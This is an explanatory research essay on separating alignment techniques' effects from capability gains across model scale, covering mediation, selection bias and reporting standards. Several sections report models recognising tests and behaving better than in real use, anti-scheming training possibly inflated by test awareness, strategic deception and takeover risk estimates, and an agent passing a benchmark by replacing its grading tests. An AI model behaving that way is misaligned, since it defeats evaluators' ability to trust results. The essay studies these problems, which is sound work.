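Fitting a line makes it possible to subtract the score that capability predicts. Dividing scores by a measure of model size instead can produce a relationship that wasn't there. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, with scores on TruthfulQA. Across eight Pythia models, larger models did better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA, and the correlation between the scores was −0.989. After Amin divided both scores by the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token), the correlation became +0.963. It also changed from negative to positive in the other four model families tested this way.

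Amin takes this as support for the idea that narrow models can't express reasoning and truthfulness at the same time, so that wider models would avoid the conflict. But he acknowledges that dividing both scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. An invented example shows how strong this effect is:

| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
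|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 12.5 | 10 |

Dividing by width changes the correlation between the scores from −0.99 to +0.99. Width grows much faster than either score changes, so both divided scores fall as the models get wider, and the widest model looks worst at both tasks. Shuffling the truthfulness scores among the models before dividing makes almost no difference. If they become 40, 45 and 42, the correlation after division is still above 0.99.

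Amin's other evidence for his explanation includes an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Widening the final step that turns internal activity into words raised his measure of the association between reasoning and truthfulness from 0.639 to 0.805. The divided scores don't add support for this result, because they would probably have shown a positive correlation even if width had no effect on truthfulness.

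The original correlation of −0.989 also does not by itself show that either score affects the other, because any two scores that change steadily with size will be strongly correlated across a single family. Fitting each score against the logarithm of size and correlating the residuals would show whether models that reason unusually well for their size are also unusually untruthful. With only eight models, though, that partial correlation would have to be very strong to be distinguishable from chance.

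## When adjusting for capability gives the wrong answer

Dividing by model size is a faulty way to adjust for capability, but even a sound adjustment can mislead. If a technique works partly by making a model more capable, subtracting the score predicted from the model's new capability removes part of the technique's effect.

### What affects what

More training compute makes a model more capable, and capability raises or lowers its safety score, depending on the test. An alignment technique can change the score in two ways. It may change behaviour directly, for example by teaching a model to refuse requests for malware. It may also make the model more capable, perhaps better at working out what a request is for, and the added capability changes the score.

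The developer's effort (the skill, money and data behind a model) affects how capable the model is and whether the developer applies the technique. It also affects how well the model behaves, independently of its capability and the technique.

A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Capability measured after treatment is a mediator because the technique may already have changed it. Capability measured before treatment can't be a mediator, but it can still distort a comparison if developers mostly treat their most capable models, so researchers should adjust for it.

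Pearl (2013) defines the relevant effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Let S(T, C) be the safety score of a model with capability C, where T is 1 with the technique and 0 without it. C₀ and C₁ are the model's capability without and with the technique, respectively.

total effect = S(1, C₁) − S(0, C₀)

natural direct effect = S(1, C₀) − S(0, C₀)

natural indirect effect = S(0, C₁) − S(0, C₀)

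In the first invented example, the total effect is 8 points (78 − 70) and the indirect effect is 3 points (73 − 70). If the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, the direct effect is the remaining 5 points, which is the differential safety progress.

### Three estimates from four models

Suppose the new model's capability is 60 before treatment and 66 afterwards, and each point of capability adds half a point of safety. In the table, B is the untreated new model and C is the treated one. A and D are other models that follow the same rules.

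| Model | Technique | Capability before treatment | Capability when tested | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| B | No | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| C | Yes | 60 | 66 | 78 |
| D | Yes | 80 | 86 | 88 |

The treated models score 18 points higher on average, but they were also more capable to begin with. Adjusting for their capability before treatment gives the technique's total effect, 8 points. Adjusting instead for their capability at testing gives 5 points, even though removing the technique from C would lower its score by 8.

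The error is largest when a technique works only by drawing out ability the model already had. Suppose it raises measured capability from 60 to 76 and has no direct effect on safety. Safety rises from 70 to 78, but the line predicts 78 for a capability of 76, so the residual is zero. A researcher who looked only at the residual would conclude that the technique had done nothing.

Adjusting for capability can also make a technique look better than it is. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of education on breast cancer in *Not always towards the null*. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking and raised it by other routes. In total it added 2 percentage points of risk, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13. A safety technique could produce the same pattern on a test where more capable models score lower. If the technique directly adds 8 points but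 also increases capability, which lowers the score by 6, the score rises by only 2 points while the adjusted estimate is 8.

Differences in developer effort add another error. Suppose untreated model E also has a capability of 66 because its developer used cleaner data, which also added 4 points of safety. E scores 77, so comparing it with C gives a direct effect of 1 point instead of 5. An untreated model needs some other advantage to match a treated model's capability, and that advantage may also affect safety. If E's developer had gained capability at the expense of safety, the comparison would overstate the direct effect.

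### When the direct effect is the right one

Pearl uses a drug that causes headaches to show when a direct effect is useful to know. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to remove the side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin. Similarly, if an AI developer's ordinary training already brings out an ability that a safety technique would also bring out, the developer can expect only the technique's direct effect, the part that doesn't depend on bringing out that ability.

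However, the direct effect can depend on the level of capability. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for this patient the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the untreated level, even though the drug would work if a doctor supplied the aspirin. Similarly, training might teach a model safety rules and improve its reasoning, but the rules might help only if the model reasons well. Neither change would then have an effect alone, so a paper that reports a direct effect has to state the level of capability at which it applies.

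These effects are hard to measure in people because that would require testing the same patient both with and without the treatment. Researchers can copy a model and test it both ways. They could also train a third copy on general reasoning data with no safety content until its capability matches the treated copy's. If the third copy scores 73, 3 of the 8 points came through capability. All three copies have the same developer, so differences in developer effort can't distort the comparison as they did with E. The remaining weakness is that two models with equal capability scores may be good at different things.

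### Studying only released models

Limiting a study to certain models is also a form of adjustment, and developers limit most studies by choosing which models to release. Suppose two developers each train four models that would score 50, 60, 70 and 80 without the technique. One developer applies it and gets 58, 68, 78 and 88. Both release only models that score at least 65. The untreated releases average 75 and the treated ones 78, so the technique seems to add 3 points when it adds 8. The gap shrinks because the technique raised the 60-point model to 68, enough for release, and including that model lowers the treated average.

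Selection can even create an apparent trade-off between safety and capability. For example, a developer might have four models, with one strong on both, one weak on both, one strong only on safety, and one strong only on capability. Safety and capability are uncorrelated in this group, but if the developer scraps the model that is weak on both, the correlation among the remaining three is −0.5. Developers could reduce both errors by publishing scores for the models they held back.

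### Should gains through capability count?

Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should aim for improvements that scaling will not produce. They cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods tuned for a fixed amount of compute tend to lose to methods that can use more compute as it becomes cheaper. They also distrust the label "safety", which they say work can acquire because a safety team did it, a company wants to look responsible, or grant-makers favour safety.

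Added capability may also raise risks that the safety score doesn't measure. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons: more capable systems are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, people will use them more and with less supervision, and they are better able to cause serious problems or gain power. Its rough guess is that, with almost no countermeasures, systems that triple the speed of AI research would carry a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, rising to 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold. On those figures, a technique that halved the risk but moved a model from the first level to the second would leave the risk ten times as high. Few techniques could add that much capability, but a safety score would not show the added risk from a smaller gain either.

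The opposing view is that a technique deserves credit when it makes a model both more useful and safer, and that alignment and capability can't be cleanly separated. Users intend a model to be competent. If it misreads a medical question and gives a dangerous answer, it has failed to do what they intended, and a technique that prevents this has made them safer. Developers are also more likely to adopt a safety technique that improves their product.

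One reply is that what a system is trying to do is different from how well it does it. Faster chips improve a system's performance without changing its aims, and a very capable system could pursue aims that nobody intended. Ren and colleagues think such distinctions make little difference on current tests of human preference. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, scores had a 62.1% correlation with capability. But they accept that dangerous edge cases might persist in more capable models, in which case current alignment tests fail to capture them. A high correlation on these tests is therefore weak evidence that alignment and capability are the same.

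The two sides disagree less about past gains than about future research. Ren and colleagues accept direct improvements in safety scores as one way to judge a technique, though they also want to know whether it makes safety rise with scale. For a technique already in use, the fair measure is its total effect, which was 8 points for the developer in the example.

Choosing the next project requires a forecast of what would happen without it. If the next generation of models will gain the 3 indirect points anyway, research on the technique adds 5 lasting points. But scaling may add ability without making models use it, in which case the technique still adds all 8. InstructGPT's large advantage over GPT-3 is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make this kind of improvement, so a funder of safety research could credit InstructGPT with the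 whole gain and still prefer to fund something else. That choice depends on what other people would have done anyway, which adjusting the scores cannot settle.

### When a model recognizes the test

Capability can also raise a safety score without making the model safer in use. A more capable model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it does with ordinary users.

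*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the internal signal of evaluation awareness grew steadily with size. Nayan and colleagues later studied 37 open models and found that instruction tuning rather than size drove the models' ability to detect tests, and that detection depended largely on the benchmark's format. The two studies measured awareness differently, so the effect of size is still uncertain.

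Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same signal in six open models. At the best layer of each model, a simple measure of internal activity correctly ranked a random test prompt against a random user prompt more than 70% of the time. The signal was present in base versions of Olmo 3 and became stronger after SFT. The signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, so a model that never mentions a test may still have recognized it.

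Even counting such mentions is difficult. An AI judge found signs of awareness in about 3–6% of answers from the trained Olmo 3 models when it used a four-point scale and was told to choose the lower category if unsure. When it used a scale from 0 to 100, it gave about 57–67% of answers a score above zero.

Researchers from Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models mentioned being tested in about 3–6% of answers to safety tests. In those answers, they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even if 6% of answers gain 18 points, the average refusal rate rises by only about 1 point. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. With the same 18-point gap, a rate of 15% would add 2.7 points.

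Part of the gap may also come from the prompts, because an obviously harmful request can make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compared answers to the same prompts and found a modest gap that varied widely but tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The rate of stated awareness was about 1% in pretraining, rose with SFT, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. The SFT data help explain the first rise, since 21% of sampled answers to safety prompts in that data mentioned a test.

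Experiments that directly change awareness have produced conflicting results about how much it matters. Heidari and colleagues describe one experiment in which stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and another, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, in which it had little effect on several open reasoning models. In a third, by Deckenbach and colleagues, fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work raised safety scores without any stated awareness. The total inflation could therefore be larger than the small amount from stated awareness.

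### Anti-scheming training and test awareness

A matched baseline does not help if the technique itself makes a model better at recognizing tests. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues trained models against scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend, and measured how often the models took covert actions. They also added and removed reasoning about being evaluated. According to Heidari and colleagues, this reasoning made covert actions less frequent, so part of the measured improvement may reflect awareness of the test. Stated awareness of being tested also rose considerably after reinforcement learning for capability, without any anti-scheming training.

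An invented example shows how large the error could be. Assume a model never acts covertly when it thinks it is in a test.

| | Tests recognized | Covert actions in tests | Covert actions in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| After training | 80% | 1% | 5% |

The rate in tests falls by almost 90%, while the rate in ordinary use only halves. If the training had left the rate in ordinary use at 10%, the rate in tests would still have fallen from 8% to 2%.

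Counting only the answers that don't mention a test adjusts for something the training changed. The tests that the trained model fails to recognize may be unusually realistic or easy. It is better to directly change the model's awareness of being tested, as Schoen and colleagues did, or to make the tests harder to recognize. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary use and reporting how much the results change.

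The alignment assessments that developers publish with new models are also less informative when a model can recognize tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. An aligned model passes the assessment 95% of the time, and a misaligned one that can't recognize tests passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If a misaligned model can recognize tests and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

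### Choosing what to adjust for

A developer deciding whether to keep a technique needs the total effect. The best estimate comes from comparing treated and untreated copies of one model, without adjusting for anything measured after treatment. If there is no untreated copy, researchers can compare different models and adjust for capability measured before treatment, such as the base model's score with worked examples in the prompt. This adjustment doesn't account for differences in developer effort.

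Adjusting for capability measured after treatment is appropriate when researchers want the direct effect. They may want it to find out whether a gain exceeds what added capability would bring, or to predict what the technique would add to a model that already has that capability. They should also report the total effect, because a developer may still need to keep a technique that has no direct effect.

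The direct effect is a starting point for choosing future research, but it needs to be combined with a forecast of what scaling and commercial work will achieve anyway. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results may not predict how it will behave with real users, and adjusting for capability doesn't fix that.

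## What a paper should report about scale

Readers can work out a technique's total or direct effect only if the paper gives the scores behind it. Four published checklists and templates for reporting tests of AI models cover much of what a reader needs, but none requires results at more than one model size.

### What existing standards require

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template for describing a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limits. One field is for baseline results, which are scores from established models or systems. A benchmark developer could fill it with scores from five sizes of one model or from five unrelated products, but only the first would help a reader see the effect of scale. In another field, for unsuitable uses, the developer could warn that the results cover only small models.

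*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for tests in which a model acts through software tools. Its 13 reporting items include statistical significance, a comparison with people and a comparison with a trivial agent, which makes no real attempt at the task. None of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every reporting item. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a trivial agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, more often than an agent built on GPT-4o. A trivial agent's score shows how many points a model can get without really attempting the task, but not how much a technique added to a particular model.

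The closest recommendation to a matched baseline is in STREAM, a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the first version, written in consultation with 23 experts, and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. Under STREAM, developers should state which safeguards were active in each test, how much computing the model could use, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. They should also give results under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, but a developer can get full marks for this by stating that it ran no such tests and explaining why.

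Even a report that follows the standard can fail to separate the effects of two changes. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample answer with made-up figures, in which extra software around the model raises its score from 47.3% to 52.6%. A larger token limit and keeping the best of five attempts then raise it to 63.7%. Because both changed at once, a reader can't tell how much of the 11.1-point gain came from each.

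Other guidance addresses different problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to quantify the precision of test results, using a comparison of two models on three tests. Error bars show how precisely researchers have measured a difference, but not whether a technique or a better base model caused it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which examined 445 language-model benchmarks for problems of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its developers intended. A paper can use a valid test and still have no untreated model for comparison.

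### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only risks that the developers had already identified, and 143 rely on single exchanges with a model rather than longer conversations. While 198 acknowledge uncertainty, they typically do so in a disclaimer. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify their scale with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

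Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark developers. They say developers should state which risks they leave out, look for new ones, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning, such as failure on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. Developers should also estimate how common and how severe each harm is, and report uncertainty. Finally, they should give clear definitions, record the exact models and settings, use prompts that resemble real use, and regularly revise their benchmarks with the people the harms affect.

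The accompanying checklist has 37 items. One covers how much scores vary across random seeds, prompt wordings and versions of the evaluator, but none covers untreated models or model size. Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark derived from government regulations and company policies, and found that the benchmark met seven items fully and 15 partly.

One of their worked examples is a good argument for printing raw scores. To estimate how often users would meet a harmful answer, Yu and colleagues use this formula:

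exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations that contain such requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. These categories made up 0.79% and 5.93% of real conversations, respectively. Multiplying each share by the fraction of requests the model did not refuse gives exposures of about 0.15% and 0.90%, but the paper prints 1.15% and 0.12%, which reverses the order of the two risks. Readers can catch the mistake only because the paper also reports the refusal rates and the shares.

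### Two comparisons in system cards

A developer's system card can compare a new release with the last one, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.8, or compare the new model with and without a safeguard. Comparing releases can't isolate one technique's effect and can also hide a gradual rise in dangerous capabilities. Suppose each release scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of hazardous biology. No single comparison looks alarming, but after five releases the score has risen by 15 points. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. They prefer comparisons with human experts, whose performance is a more stable reference point.

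The second kind of comparison can measure a safeguard's effect on the new model only if nothing else differs. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is easy to test because the developer can switch it off without changing the model. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the developer needs a copy saved before that training or one trained afterwards to stop refusing.

The copy trained to stop refusing is a poor comparison for the safeguarded model if the extra training damages its abilities. OpenAI's system card for o1 included versions with and without safety measures. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the version with safety measures scored higher on two tests of chemical and biological capability. They suggest that training the other version only to be helpful may have made it less capable. In that case, the difference between the scores would understate how much dangerous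 ability the safeguards suppress.

A card could answer both questions by reporting scores for the old and new models, each with and without the safeguard. It should also identify the exact version tested for each score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who tested only an earlier version of the released model to estimate how much the two versions differ in capability.

### Eight things to report

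A paper that claims an alignment technique works should give readers the following:

- **The untreated score at every size.** Without it, readers can't separate the technique's effect from the score the model would have had anyway.
- **Results for at least three sizes and two model families.** Any two points lie on a straight line, so a third size is the first that can reveal a bend. Three is still very few. If only chance separates the effects at three sizes, they will rise or fall steadily one time in three. A second family can expose a gain that depends on one developer's pretraining data.
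- **Every endpoint in raw units.** A paper that reports performance gap recovered should also give the floor, method and ceiling scores, since a poorly tuned ceiling model can inflate the ratio.
- **The name and size of the feedback model.** Readers need this to judge whether a small model gained ability from a larger one. The same applies to any model that wrote training answers or judged the results.
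- **Inference compute.** The number of attempts and the tokens in each answer, including hidden reasoning, show whether the treated model had more chances to get the answer right.
- **Capability before and after treatment.** The first score lets readers compare models that started at different levels. The change between the two shows whether the technique cost capability or added it. This is separate from the capabilities correlation that Ren and colleagues want for every new benchmark.
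- **Uncertainty over seeds.** The paper should state how many training runs each score comes from and how much they varied. It should also count the runs the researchers discarded, because picking the best of many can create an apparent gain.
- **The range beyond which the paper makes no claim.** This covers model sizes, families and feedback models.

Wang and colleagues' results changed a lot as they added models. They recommend that researchers report what every safety score measures, how they calculated it and which models they tested.

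### A specimen table

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers apply RLAIF to models from two families, A and B, with 1, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model from family A provides the feedback. Untreated copies receive the same SFT but no preference training. Safety and capability are each scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Each safety score is the average of four training runs with different seeds.

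| Model | Safety, untreated | Safety, treated | Effect | Capability, before and after | Tokens per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 billion | 50 | 62 | 12 | 30, 36 | 200, 210 |
| A, 8 billion | 60 | 69 | 9 | 48, 52 | 220, 230 |
| A, 30 billion | 70 | 73 | 3 | 62, 62 | 240, 250 |
| B, 1 billion | 47 | 54 | 7 | 28, 33 | 190, 390 |
| B, 8 billion | 59 | 64 | 5 | 47, 50 | 210, 420 |
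| B, 30 billion | 71 | 72 | 1 | 63, 63 | 230, 450 |

Safety scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, so each effect has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That figure excludes error from the choice of test questions, which a real paper should also report. The researchers make no claim about models above 30 billion parameters, other model families or other feedback models.

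Researchers could truthfully report that the safety score rose from 50 to 73, but that compares the smallest untreated model in family A with the largest treated one. At 30 billion parameters, the technique adds only 3 points in family A and 1 in family B. The first effect is about two standard errors and the second less than one, so there is only weak evidence that the technique helps the largest models.

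There is stronger evidence that the effect shrinks with size. Between the smallest and largest models, it falls by 9 points in family A and 6 in family B, each with a standard error of 2 points. A reader can use the raw scores to rule out that the treated models were simply running out of room to improve, since family A's effect also falls in log-odds, from 0.49 to 0.15.

One possible reason is that the small models were learning from a larger feedback model. That would explain why they became more capable during treatment, while the models as large as the feedback model did not. But the technique may also just work less well on larger models. Treating the smallest models again, with a feedback model of their own size, would help separate these explanations.

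In family B, the treated models write about twice as much per answer as the untreated ones, so some of their gain may come from extra inference compute. The researchers should test the untreated models with the same token budget.

A straight line fitted to family A's effects against the logarithm of model size would predict that the technique lowers a 300-billion-parameter model's score by about 2 points. The table has no data to test that prediction, so the stated range ends at 30 billion parameters.

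### Can small groups afford this?

The specimen table requires 48 training runs. If the cost of a run is proportional to model size, and untreated copies cost as much as treated ones, the table costs about 21 times as much as one treated run at 30 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own recommendations. They write that adoption will depend on resources, and that this could worsen inequalities between research groups.

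Most of that compute goes to repeating the largest runs. Adding the two smaller sizes to a study that already trains a 30-billion-parameter model raises the compute by only 30%. Researchers can also start from a published SFT checkpoint, so the untreated copies need only testing. If they then train each of the largest models only once, the total falls to about 4.4 times the compute of a single run, but they can no longer measure how much results vary between runs at the size that may matter most.

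Open model families make such grids possible, and shared results can reduce the computing needed for testing. Desai and colleagues tested models from 31 families, including open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and published the models' answers and scores for individual questions. To save computing, they used a sample of 1,000 questions from each larger benchmark. Other researchers can use these results to estimate how scores vary with size. But all the models had already gone through instruction tuning, so their scores can't replace scores from base models.

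A group that can afford to test only one model size can still publish a useful result. It should leave the rows for other sizes empty and claim an effect only for the model it tested.

### Access to untreated frontier models

Outside researchers usually can't obtain an untreated copy of a leading commercial model. Open models are only a partial substitute, since a method that works on them may fail at production scale, as the weak-to-strong method did on Claude Sonnet 4.

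The developer could also give an independent evaluator access to both copies. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers share details too dangerous to publish with a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in their report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with outside organizations.

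An evaluator could run the same tests on copies of a model trained with and without the alignment technique, and publish the scores without releasing either copy. Readers would still have to trust that the untreated copy was a fair match, so the evaluator should confirm which saved version the developer supplied and what training separates it from the treated copy.

### Meeting a checklist in form only

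A paper can satisfy a checklist without giving good evidence. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming tasks, received credit on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for taking steps against cheating and discussing its possible effects. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks, by replacing the tests that grade its work. They found the flaw by checking whether an agent could reach those tests, which a different part of the checklist covers.

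Reporting requirements are harder to satisfy superficially when they ask for numbers. A researcher can answer "yes" to a question about baselines after testing one convenient model, but a table with a row for every model size makes missing scores obvious. Naming a gap is also useful. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to improve on published scientific models, goes through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. The study does include a baseline that only tunes settings, which helps separate the effect of the agents' new ideas from that of extra tuning.

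Researchers can still wait until they have seen the results to choose which sizes and tests to put in the table. STREAM asks developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they recorded this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Researchers studying an alignment technique could do the same by recording, before training begins, the model sizes, the main safety test and the smallest effect that would count as a success. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of their audit, but they had no independent timestamps and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore describe all their analyses as exploratory.
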